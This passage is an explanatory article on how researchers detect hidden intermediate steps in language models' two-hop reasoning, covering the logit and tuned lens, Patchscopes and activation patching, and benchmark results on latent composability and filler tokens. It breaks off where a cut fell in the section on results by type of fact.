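# Decoding the hidden steps of multi-hop reasoning in language models, layer by layer

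## What is a two-hop question, and how is a hidden intermediate step looked for?

Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question by combining two or more facts when the question doesn't name the link between them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer such questions immediately, without writing out the intermediate steps. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the missing link internally and used it, or connected the start and end of the question directly because they often appeared together in its training text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to tell these cases apart by decoding the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer.

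In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why the difference matters. First, a model that combines facts when it needs them does not have to store every conclusion separately, so it uses its parameters (the numbers set during training) more efficiently. Second, engineers can edit a single fact in a trained model, but if the model recalls stored conclusions instead of working them out, the edit will not update the conclusions that depend on that fact.

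### One question and its parts

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as its running example. The correct completion is "Yoko Ono". A hop is a step from one entity to another through a relation, and working out this answer from the facts takes two hops: from the song to its performer, then from the performer to his spouse. John Lennon links the two facts, but the query doesn't name him.

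| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | source entity | Imagine |
| r1 | first relation | performer |
| e2 | bridge entity | John Lennon |
| r2 | second relation | spouse |
| e3 | target entity | Yoko Ono |
| t1 | last token of the source entity | the end of "Imagine" |
| t2 | last token of the query | "is" |

A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a whole word or a piece of one. Position t1 matters because the phrase "the performer of Imagine" ends there, and t2 matters because the model produces its next word from there.

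Researchers write each fact as a triple, such as (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), and often take the triples from Wikidata, a public database. Yang and colleagues treat a relation as a function that returns a single entity, either the only match or the best-known one, so the answer to the two-hop query is r2(r1(e1)), here spouse(performer(Imagine)). Each fact also has a one-hop query, "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", which researchers can use to check whether a model supplies each fact separately before they test the combination.

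A model can also write "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" first and then name the spouse. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Latent reasoning* is reaching an answer through intermediate steps that the model computes but does not write. In the example, a model reasoning latently would identify Lennon internally and then use that result to find Ono. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), calls chain-of-thought reasoning explicit and latent reasoning implicit. Yang and colleagues warn that a single prediction may draw on several routes at once, from relying on words that tend to occur together to actually combining the facts. Some of these routes are shortcuts, which skip the bridge entity.

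### Layers, and why a quick answer has only so many of them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers as writing to a shared stream, where each layer keeps the old vector and adds two updates to it.

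hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention update + MLP update

The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds up their information using those weights. This is how information about "Imagine" can reach "is". The MLP sublayer (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network) works on each token separately and transforms the information attention has brought there. Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often retrieve facts, so an MLP at the end of "Imagine" is a plausible place for the model to retrieve Lennon. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

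Within one pass, information travels only upward and forward, because each layer takes its input from the layer below and a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "performer" therefore contains nothing about Imagine, which comes later. The hidden state at t1 can draw on the whole phrase "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", including both relations, and lacks only the "is". So t1 is the earliest place where the model could identify Lennon from the query. The architecture allows the model to then look up the spouse at t1 itself, or to use attention to carry an intermediate result to t2 and look up the spouse there.

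If the model answers immediately, both hops have to fit into one pass through the layers. The open models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80 layers. Suppose that a 32-layer model first represents Lennon at t1 in layer 10. Position t2 can then receive this result in layer 11 at the earliest, which leaves 22 layers for the transfer, the second lookup and the preparation of the output. If the model first represents Lennon in layer 25, only seven layers remain. Each layer runs only once per pass and has its own weights, so once the model has reached layer 26, it can no longer retrieve a fact that only layer 8 can retrieve.

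Writing the intermediate step down removes this constraint. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer upward and can use every layer for the second hop. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve, in one pass, problems whose number of serial steps grows with the size of the input. A two-hop question always has two steps, so this result does not rule out answering it in one pass. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model can retrieve the right facts at the right layers.

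### Reading a hidden state as words

The numbers in a hidden state carry no labels. The simplest way to get words out of them is the *logit lens*, a method from 2020. The researcher takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final output step to it, as though the layers above did not exist:

softmax(LayerNorm(h) W_U)

Here h is the hidden state, and LayerNorm rescales it for the output step. The matrix W_U holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the rescaled h and a token's output vector number by number, then adding the products, gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

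A toy model with hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three names can illustrate the calculation, with the normalisation left out. The hidden state is h = (2, 1), and the output vectors are (1, 1) for Lennon, (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Ono. Lennon's score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, Paris's is 2 and Ono's is 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A researcher who got this result at t1 would report Lennon, the bridge entity, as the top candidate there.

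The logit lens can work because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show that the lens gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2, its readings approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer, but Belrose and colleagues found it much less dependable on other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half of the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings systematically favoured certain words, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the outputs of a small and a large version of Pythia differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

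One cause is that a middle layer need not encode information in the format the output step uses, which can make the lens's reading badly misleading. In the toy model, rotating (2, 1) by a quarter turn gives (−1, 2). No information is lost, since a later layer could rotate the vector back. But the lens now scores Ono at 2, Lennon at 1 and Paris at −1, which gives Ono the highest probability, 0.71.

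Names are also hard to detect because the lens reads single tokens and most names have several. Yang and colleagues measure the recall of a bridge entity by the log probability of the first token of its name. For John Lennon, that token may well be "John", which is also the first token of many other people's names. The researchers ran a control experiment and judged the measure a reasonable proxy.

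The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned correction for each layer. It replaces h with A h + b before the output step, where the matrix A and the vector b are trained so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the toy case, A would turn the vector back. The corrected readings are less biased and predict the output more accurately, but training them to match the output is also a weakness for two-hop queries, because the output is Ono and the researcher is looking for Lennon. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the plain logit lens does. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads a hidden state through its average effect on the model's later outputs.

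### Letting the model describe its own hidden state

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that returns whole phrases. It inserts a hidden state into a second prompt so that the model generates text describing what the state encodes. Biran and colleagues applied this method to two-hop queries.

1. They ran the model on the query and saved the hidden state of one token at one layer, for instance t1 at layer 8.
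2. They gave the model a second prompt with no connection to the query. It begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues with entries of the same form for Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends in a bare "x".
3. While the model processed this prompt, they overwrote the hidden state of "x" at a chosen layer with the saved one.
4. They let the model carry on and looked at the text it generated.

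The entries each give a name followed by a description, and the model continues this pattern for whatever has replaced "x". If the saved state encodes Lennon, the continuation should name him and describe him as a musician. Biran and colleagues inserted each saved state at every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time. They counted the bridge entity as present if any continuation was about it. This criterion is generous because it allows close to a hundred attempts per saved state in a 32-layer model.

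In one example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues saved the state of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive early layers of Vicuna 13B. The states from layers 1 and 2 gave a description of a country in the United Kingdom. The state from layer 5 gave a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the state from layer 6 gave Diana herself, with her dates. The logit lens mostly fails at such early layers. It is a special case of the newer method in which the researcher inserts the saved state, unchanged, at the last layer.

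A positive result can mislead. Nothing more from the query can enter the second run, but the layers after the insertion can still add knowledge of their own, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. A state that encoded only the song could yield "Imagine: a song by John Lennon", with the second run supplying the name. A continuation that is about Lennon is therefore better evidence than one that only mentions him. A negative result is weak evidence too. Barez and colleagues point out that the inserted vector can put the model in a condition unlike anything in its training, which may distort or lose what the vector contained.

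### Information that is present and information that is used

If the lens and the inserted prompt both give Lennon at t1, that hidden state contains information about Lennon, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information to find Ono. The song's title may produce a representation of Lennon in any sentence, even one about the song's length, and the layers above may not use it. Barez and colleagues make this point about every method that only decodes, because a hidden state can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation uses. They recommend treating such findings as hypotheses and testing them by intervention.

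The standard intervention is *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state, or another internal value, with one from a different run to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which applies directly to the example. The model is first run on "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", where the bridge entity is Beyoncé and the answer is Jay-Z, and the hidden state at the last token of "Halo" is saved at some layer. The model is then run on the query about Imagine, with the state at t1 in the same layer replaced by the saved one. The effect is the difference in a chosen score between the normal and patched runs, such as the logit of Ono minus the logit of Jay-Z. If the answer moves towards Jay-Z, the patched state carried something that the model uses. Repeating this for each layer and token shows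 where that information matters.

This result doesn't yet identify the "something", because the two prompts differ in both the song and the performer, and the patch swaps both. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, and that a result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. An effect at a low layer may come from the title alone, before the model has identified any performer, so researchers need additional controls to attribute the effect to the bridge entity.

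The direction of the patch also matters. The clean prompt is a query the model answers correctly, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Putting a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was *necessary*. These tests can disagree. If the answer needs two states together, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either state is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one has no effect. This second case would arise in a model that has both a two-hop route to Ono and a memorised link from the song to her, and a researcher who only damaged the state at t1 could wrongly conclude that Lennon plays no part.

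Other components can also compensate when one is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70 percent of a disabled component's contribution, so disabling a component can have a small effect even if it normally plays a large role. Back-patching, a variant of patching that uses a single query, feeds a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, which gives the model more layers to finish its computation.

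## How often do models answer correctly without writing the intermediate step?

Before looking for the intermediate step, John Lennon, in a model's hidden states, it helps to know how often the model reaches the final answer, Yoko Ono, when it has to answer immediately. A model may answer incorrectly because it lacks one of the two facts, or because it knows both but fails to combine them. An early measure of multi-hop reasoning separates these cases by counting only questions for which the model knows both facts.

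### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) call the share of multi-hop questions a model gets wrong, among those whose individual facts it knows, the *compositionality gap*. To measure it on two-hop questions, a researcher asks the model the two-hop question and both one-hop questions, and includes the two-hop question only if the model answers both one-hop questions correctly.

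Suppose a model gets both single facts right for 600 of 1,000 two-hop questions and answers 360 of those 600 correctly. It fails on the other 240, so its gap is 240 / 600, or 40 percent. The 400 questions for which it gets at least one fact wrong don't count, even if it answers them correctly.

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. The gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion parameters, according to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026). A larger model usually knows more single facts, so it can answer more two-hop questions in total while its gap stays the same.

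Later models still show the gap. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on a wider range of tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. They compared models on four tasks with 100 questions each: translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum, naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

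| Models compared | Gap of the first | Gap of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gains from size shrink as models grow, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found none between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The two reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens to reason before answering, so their lower gaps reflect written reasoning and are weak evidence about latent reasoning. The gap also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Depending on which of the full set of 18 tasks it was given, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 percent of the questions whose separate steps it could do.

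### Correct answers that skip the bridge entity

The gap counts every correct two-hop answer as a success, however the model reached it. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* with a query that asks where the Summer Olympics took place in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born, and ends with "the country of". To answer in two hops, a model goes from Johansson to 1984, then from 1984 to the United States.

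A model can also answer correctly without working out the year. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her together with the United States, and a model that has learned this association can answer "United States" while ignoring the Olympics. Yang and colleagues call this a subject-object shortcut. In a relation-object shortcut, a model may guess "United States" without using her name, because it commonly follows the words "the country of". A correct answer to the query about Imagine could also come from a shortcut, since a text about the song may well mention Yoko Ono.

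The model may also have seen the whole two-hop question answered in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) raise this possibility in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* about their own test of frontier models on the questions from *Hopping Too Late*. The models did better with a chain of thought than without one, and the difference seemed to shrink as models grew. But Balesni and colleagues controlled for only some shortcuts and do not treat the scores without a chain of thought as a measure of reasoning.

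Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus, for documents that mention both the source and target entities of questions in Compositional Celebrities, a dataset by Press and colleagues. They found at least one such document for 85 percent of the 8,693 questions. The figure was 100 percent for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21 percent for questions about that country's name in Urdu. A shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the link between the two entities or used it, but it does make a correct answer to one of these questions weak evidence that the model made both hops.

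### A dataset without the usual shortcuts

To get stronger evidence, Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES, starting from about 100,000 pairs of linked facts in Wikidata. They chose combinations that people rarely write about, such as a person's year of birth and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. They dropped cases in which another well-known fact connects the source and target, such as when the country that hosted an event was also the person's birth country.

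Some bridge entities are easy to guess from a name. The University of Washington is presumably in the United States, so asking for its country's national anthem is close to a one-hop question. Yang and colleagues asked two smaller models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from only the name of the university or person, and removed the question if either guessed correctly.

The last filter is meant to remove questions whose source and target appeared together in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers instead searched six public corpora containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They kept a question only if no document contained both the source and the target under any of their known names. This test is stricter than necessary because models usually train on pieces of documents, and two names at opposite ends of a long text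 may never have appeared in the same piece. It can also miss cases, since a closed model may have trained on documents outside the six corpora. After this step and some thinning of the most common question types, 7,232 questions remained.

More exclusions depend on the model under test. To catch guesses, the researchers remove information from the query, so that "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" becomes "the year the person was born" or just "the year". If the model answers the full query correctly and also gives that answer to a stripped version, the question is *guessable* and drops out. It is *unusable* if the model lists several candidates or writes the bridge entity before the answer. What is left gives the *latent composability*:

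latent composability = two-hop queries answered correctly / queries whose two single facts the model knows

Without the exclusions, this measure would equal 100 percent minus the compositionality gap. The rule for guessable questions makes it conservative, because the rule keeps failures but removes some successes. A success is removed whenever the model gives the same answer to the stripped query, even if it went through the bridge entity to answer the full question.

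### Countries against years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, and two models that were among the best of 2024 came out on top.

| Latent composability | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions left after filtering have a year as their bridge entity. Only 166 have a country, since people often appear in the same document as their country's national anthem or capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45 percent on an even mix of country and year questions. Neither that figure nor its overall score measures two-hop ability in general, and Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results by type of question.

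The surprising result for countries rests on few questions. To check whether undetected shortcuts could explain it, the researchers searched Google and removed every question whose source and target appeared together in a search result. Among the five models that still had at least 30 questions, latent composability fell by an average of only 3 percent of its earlier value. The researchers suggest that facts about countries may appear together more often in training data, but they did not test this.

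Shortcuts inflate scores. On a comparison set with nearly the same mix of relations but no filters, average latent composability was about three times as high. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because removing pairs that appear together also tends to remove famous people and places, and a model may have learned the facts about obscure ones less firmly even when it can state them.

Yang and colleagues could check the training text of one model, OLMo 7B, because its developers published all of it in the order the model processed it, along with 557 snapshots of the model taken during training. The researchers found 110 questions whose source and target never appeared in the same training sequence, whose single facts the model had learned at some point, and which it was unlikely to answer by guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage of training, 12 of those only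 after it had learned both single facts. The successes are few, but their timing is what one would expect if the model was combining the facts.

### What writing the step adds

The same models did far better when they could write out their reasoning first. GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6 to 92.8 percent. The low latent scores therefore didn't come from the model misreading the questions or from facts too obscure for it to use. When a model answered a question correctly latently, it almost always answered it correctly with a chain of thought too.

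Larger size also improved written reasoning much more than latent reasoning. On questions where both models could be scored, GPT-4o's latent composability was 6.7 percentage points above that of the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 2.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues think written reasoning helps because it puts the bridge entity in the text, where the model can process it from the first layer. Two of their observations support this. In 96 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with a chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge entity. When they told it to think step by step but only internally, with a hint to identify the year first, its latent composability was 6.1 percent, no better than before.

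They then used Patchscopes to examine a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on the questions for which it knew each individual fact. They decoded the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". To avoid suggesting a country, they replaced the second prompt's entry about Syria with one about the video game StarCraft. The model named the bridge entity more often for country questions than for year questions, which matches the order of the scores.

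Many year questions therefore seem to fail at the first hop, where the model may never form a clear representation of the year. But the comparison covers two groups of questions in one model, and the groups differ in other ways besides how well the first hop works. The method may also favour countries, because "Cambodia" fits the second prompt's pattern of names and descriptions better than a bare year does.

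### Newer models, three hops and filler tokens

The models in these tests date from 2024. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results for newer models on two-hop and three-hop questions, again without any written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent and 7 percent. Adding a hop lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by a little over two fifths and Claude Opus 4's by more than three quarters.

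*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score rose from 18 to 34 percent when Greenblatt had the model read a count from 1 to 300 before answering. Such *filler tokens* carry no information about the question. An earlier experiment replaced a model's written reasoning with rows of periods and found no benefit, so the ability to benefit from filler tokens seems to be recent.

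Filler adds positions but not layers, so a chain of dependent steps still has to fit into the same depth. But the model can process parts of the problem at several positions and collect the results at the end. Greenblatt also tried repeating the question. Unlike filler, the repeated tokens have content, and "performer" in the second copy can draw on "Imagine" in the first, which the original "performer" could not do because it came before "Imagine".

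Brauer and colleagues found a similar effect in models with public weights. In one of their tasks, the model must give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, so it has to recall the city and then its spelling.

| Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen 3 480B | 43% | 47% |

Filler tokens helped only when they came between the question and the answer. This is expected from the architecture, because tokens before the question can't use information from it. The scores are hard to compare with those for other two-hop questions, because even a model that didn't know the city would sometimes guess the right letter. There are only 26 letters, and some are much more common than others at the end of place names.

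*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 post, reports results for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 37 benchmarks with no chain of thought. It uses them to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The post puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

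The improvement was especially clear on tasks that require sequential steps, including a test called n-hop look-up. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction because, according to the same post, Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and scores that close to the maximum can't show how far a model's ability extends. A time horizon in minutes also can't be converted into a share of two-hop questions, so it can't be compared directly with the scores above.

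### Why 60 percent and 8 percent can't be compared

Newer models have very probably improved, but comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8 percent in 2024 with Gemini 3 Pro's 60 percent in 2026 doesn't show by how much, because the two figures are shares of different things.

Greenblatt reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Yang and colleagues report latent composability, which counts only the questions where the model gets both single facts right and excludes guessable ones. The same answers can therefore produce different figures. The model in the earlier example got both facts right for 600 of 1,000 questions and answered 360 of those correctly. If it got none of the others right, its accuracy is 36 percent, while its composability before any exclusions is 60 percent. If 200 of its 360 correct answers were guessable, excluding those questions leaves 160 correct answers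 out of 400, a latent composability of 40 percent.

The questions and prompts differ as well. Nearly all SOCRATES questions depend on years, by far the harder of its two main types. Yang and colleagues told their models to fill in a blank and gave them no filler tokens, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had 300 extra tokens when it scored 34 percent on three-hop questions. Because of such differences, GPT-4o's 84.5 percent on country questions doesn't establish that it is a better latent reasoner than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 60 percent. Measuring the change between generations would require giving old and new models the same questions under the same prompt, and counting only the questions whose single facts all the models know.

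## Does the unstated intermediate entity appear in the hidden states?

To find out whether the bridge entity contributes to an answer, researchers look for it in the hidden states while the model processes the query. Yang and colleagues did this on a large scale in February 2024, before the work on SOCRATES. Their main example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The source entity is the song, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the target entity is his mother, Lula.

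The researchers built a dataset called TwoHopFact from Wikidata. It contains 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prompts cover 52 types of fact combination, such as the birth city of a novel's author and the president of the country with a given national anthem. The types differ greatly in size, with 31 prompts asking for the spouse of an organisation's chief executive and 3,761 asking for the country where a video game's developer has its headquarters. The researchers tested Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

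They did not require the model to know both facts or to answer correctly, because they were looking for signs of a two-hop route even in prompts where some other route decides the answer. They also did not filter out prompts that allow shortcuts, though they later did so for SOCRATES. One prompt asks who founded the organisation led by Vasily Levanov, and a model can answer correctly by repeating his name. Another asks in which country the president of Somalia was born.

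### Comparing one name across two prompts

Yang and colleagues measure the first hop with an *entity recall score*, the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name. They compute it after each layer, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In the example, this is the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". This position is usually t1, the end of the source entity, but in "the country with Warsaw as its capital", the source entity is "Warsaw" and the phrase ends at "capital".

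A single score is hard to interpret because some names are more common than others and the lens is biased toward certain words. The researchers therefore computed the score for "Stevie" in the original prompt and, at the same layer, in a version changed so that the phrase no longer described Stevie Wonder. The first hop counted as a success if the original prompt gave the higher score. If the description made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

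They changed the prompt in two ways. *Entity substitution* replaces the source entity, so "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes "the singer of 'Thriller'". *Relation substitution* keeps the song but replaces the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

The test can succeed even when the bridge entity isn't the lens's top word. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each would have a probability of about 0.00003 if all were equally likely. If the lens gives "Stevie" a probability of 0.00003 after "the singer of 'Thriller'" and 0.00006 after "the singer of 'Superstition'", the log probability rises by 0.69 and the prompt counts as a success, even though thousands of other tokens may still rank above "Stevie". A success rate of 71 percent means that the right description raised the name's probability in 71 percent of the comparisons, not that the name was the lens's top word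 that often.

The two substitutions address different alternative explanations. The title "Superstition" may evoke Stevie Wonder whatever the prompt asks about the song. Entity substitution can't exclude this, because it changes the title. Relation substitution keeps the title, so a higher score for the original prompt must come from the words "the singer of". But many of the replacement phrases are odd or negative, such as "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital". Such wording may make any country's name less likely to come next, so the original prompt's higher score might not be specific to Croatia.

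### The first hop is visible, and more so in the largest model

The success rate varies from layer to layer. These are the highest rates for each model:

| First hop, highest success rate | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Relation substitution | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

All six rates are well above 0.5, so the description affects how readable the bridge entity is. The effect is clearest in the 70-billion-parameter model, especially when the song stays the same and only the relation changes.

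For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.71 comes from layer 31, the last layer (Yang and colleagues count from 0). The lens reading there is the model's prediction for the word after "the singer of 'Superstition'". No later layer can use that state, so the 0.71 can't describe an intermediate result on the way to the answer. The relation-substitution peak is in layer 20, which leaves 11 layers for the rest of the computation. The success rates don't show when the model completes the first hop. Researchers later used Patchscopes to estimate this.

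### Does stronger recall bring the answer closer to what the model knows?

The second hop is harder to observe because the model has to use stored information about Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a model doing this should respond similarly to "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Even a model that wrongly completes the second prompt with "Mary" should complete the first the same way.

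Their *consistency score* compares the two output distributions, p2 for the two-hop prompt and p1 for the one-hop prompt:

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to words that are likely under the other. The researchers average the cross-entropy in both directions and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means greater similarity. In a toy example, the vocabulary has only two words, "Lula" and "Mary", and the one-hop prompt gives "Lula" a probability of 0.80.

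| Probability of "Lula" after the two-hop prompt | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.80 |
| 0.70 | −0.58 |
| 0.80 | −0.50 |
| 0.85 | −0.47 |

The score rises as the two outputs become more alike, but it doesn't peak when they are identical. It is higher at 0.85 than at 0.80 because cross-entropy also rewards confidence in a word that the other output favours. Part of an increase can therefore come from a more confident answer instead of a closer match.

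To test the second hop, the researchers checked whether making Stevie Wonder more readable would also increase consistency:

1. They ran the two-hop prompt and took the hidden state h at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", at one layer.
2. They computed the gradient g of the recall score, which is the direction in which a small change to h raises the score for "Stevie" fastest.
3. They replaced h with h + αg, where α is the size of the change, and ran the remaining layers to see how this affected consistency.
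4. They counted the prompt as a success if consistency began to rise as α increased from zero.

The last step asks whether this derivative is positive:

d/dα consistency(h + αg), at α = 0, = ∇consistency(h) · g

The right-hand side is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive if a small step in the direction that makes "Stevie" more readable also makes the two answers more alike. Two unrelated directions would give a positive result about half the time, and the researchers confirmed this baseline with a randomly initialised model.

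The highest success rates were 0.64 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.65 for the 13-billion and 0.61 for the 70-billion. These are above chance but lower than most of the first-hop rates, and they don't improve with model size. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the compositionality gap didn't shrink in larger GPT-3 models. If a larger model gets better at finding the bridge entity but not at using it, its two-hop answers will improve less than its knowledge of single facts.

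The test counts only the direction of the change. An intervention that makes "Lula" very slightly more likely counts as much as one that turns a wrong answer into the right one, so 0.64 doesn't measure how strongly the model relies on the bridge entity. The peak for the smallest model is also very late, in layer 30. A change there can reach the end of the prompt only through layer 31, so that layer alone would have to transfer the information and look up the mother. The middle layers also gave success rates above 0.5, and more layers follow them in which a real second lookup could happen.

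To check that the consistency score reflects the use of stored knowledge, the researchers added facts to the prompt and measured the score again with the 7-billion-parameter model. When the prompt first stated that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, consistency was higher than for the plain two-hop prompt. It fell when the prompt also gave his mother's name, since the model could then copy the answer instead of recalling it. Both results fit the intended meaning of the score, but stating the singer also puts his name in both prompts being compared, which alone could make the outputs more alike.

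Pan and colleagues write in their survey that the study found LLaMA-2 models reliably recall the bridge entity but often fail to apply it to the second hop. The results support a weaker claim. The recall score shows that the entity's name becomes more readable, but not that the models recall it reliably. The second-hop test doesn't count failed answers, so a negative result shows only that one small change in one layer didn't help.

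*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the two scores to newer models, comparing Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with quantised versions, which store the parameters with fewer bits. Quantisation lowered both scores in the early layers of Llama 3 8B but made them much higher in the later ones. Quantisation is unlikely to teach a model new connections between facts, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons better.

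### Does success on one hop go with success on the other?

Latent reasoning requires both hops, so Yang and colleagues also counted how often both tests succeeded for the same prompt at the same layer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this joint rate peaked at 0.46 with entity substitution and 0.38 with relation substitution. They compared these rates with a baseline of 0.25, the rate expected if each test independently succeeded half the time.

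This baseline is too low to show a connection between the hops. The separate tests had already shown that each hop succeeds more than half the time, so the joint rate would exceed 0.25 even if the two had nothing to do with each other. A better comparison multiplies the actual success rates:

| 7B model | First hop × second hop | Expected if unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution | 0.71 × 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
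| Relation substitution | 0.63 × 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The observed joint rates are close to what two independent tests would give. There is little sign that passing the first-hop test makes a prompt more likely to pass the second-hop test, so the joint rate adds little to the separate results.

The comparison is approximate because it multiplies peaks from different layers. The products are the highest joint rates that unrelated tests could produce at any single layer. The separate rates may have been lower at the layer where the joint rate peaked, in which case the observed 0.46 could reflect a modest connection. Finding no connection also wouldn't prove that the model never combines the hops, since noise in both tests would hide a real relationship.

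With relation substitution, the joint rate rose from 0.38 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that larger models may do more multi-hop reasoning. But the largest model's better first hop is enough to explain the increase, because its peak rates for the two hops, 0.76 and 0.61, would give a joint rate of 0.46 if the hops were independent.

### Some kinds of fact give much stronger results

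The averages combine very different types of prompt. For some types, both tests succeed almost every time, while others show little or no evidence of a two-hop route. Yang and colleagues counted the types whose highest success rate exceeded a threshold:

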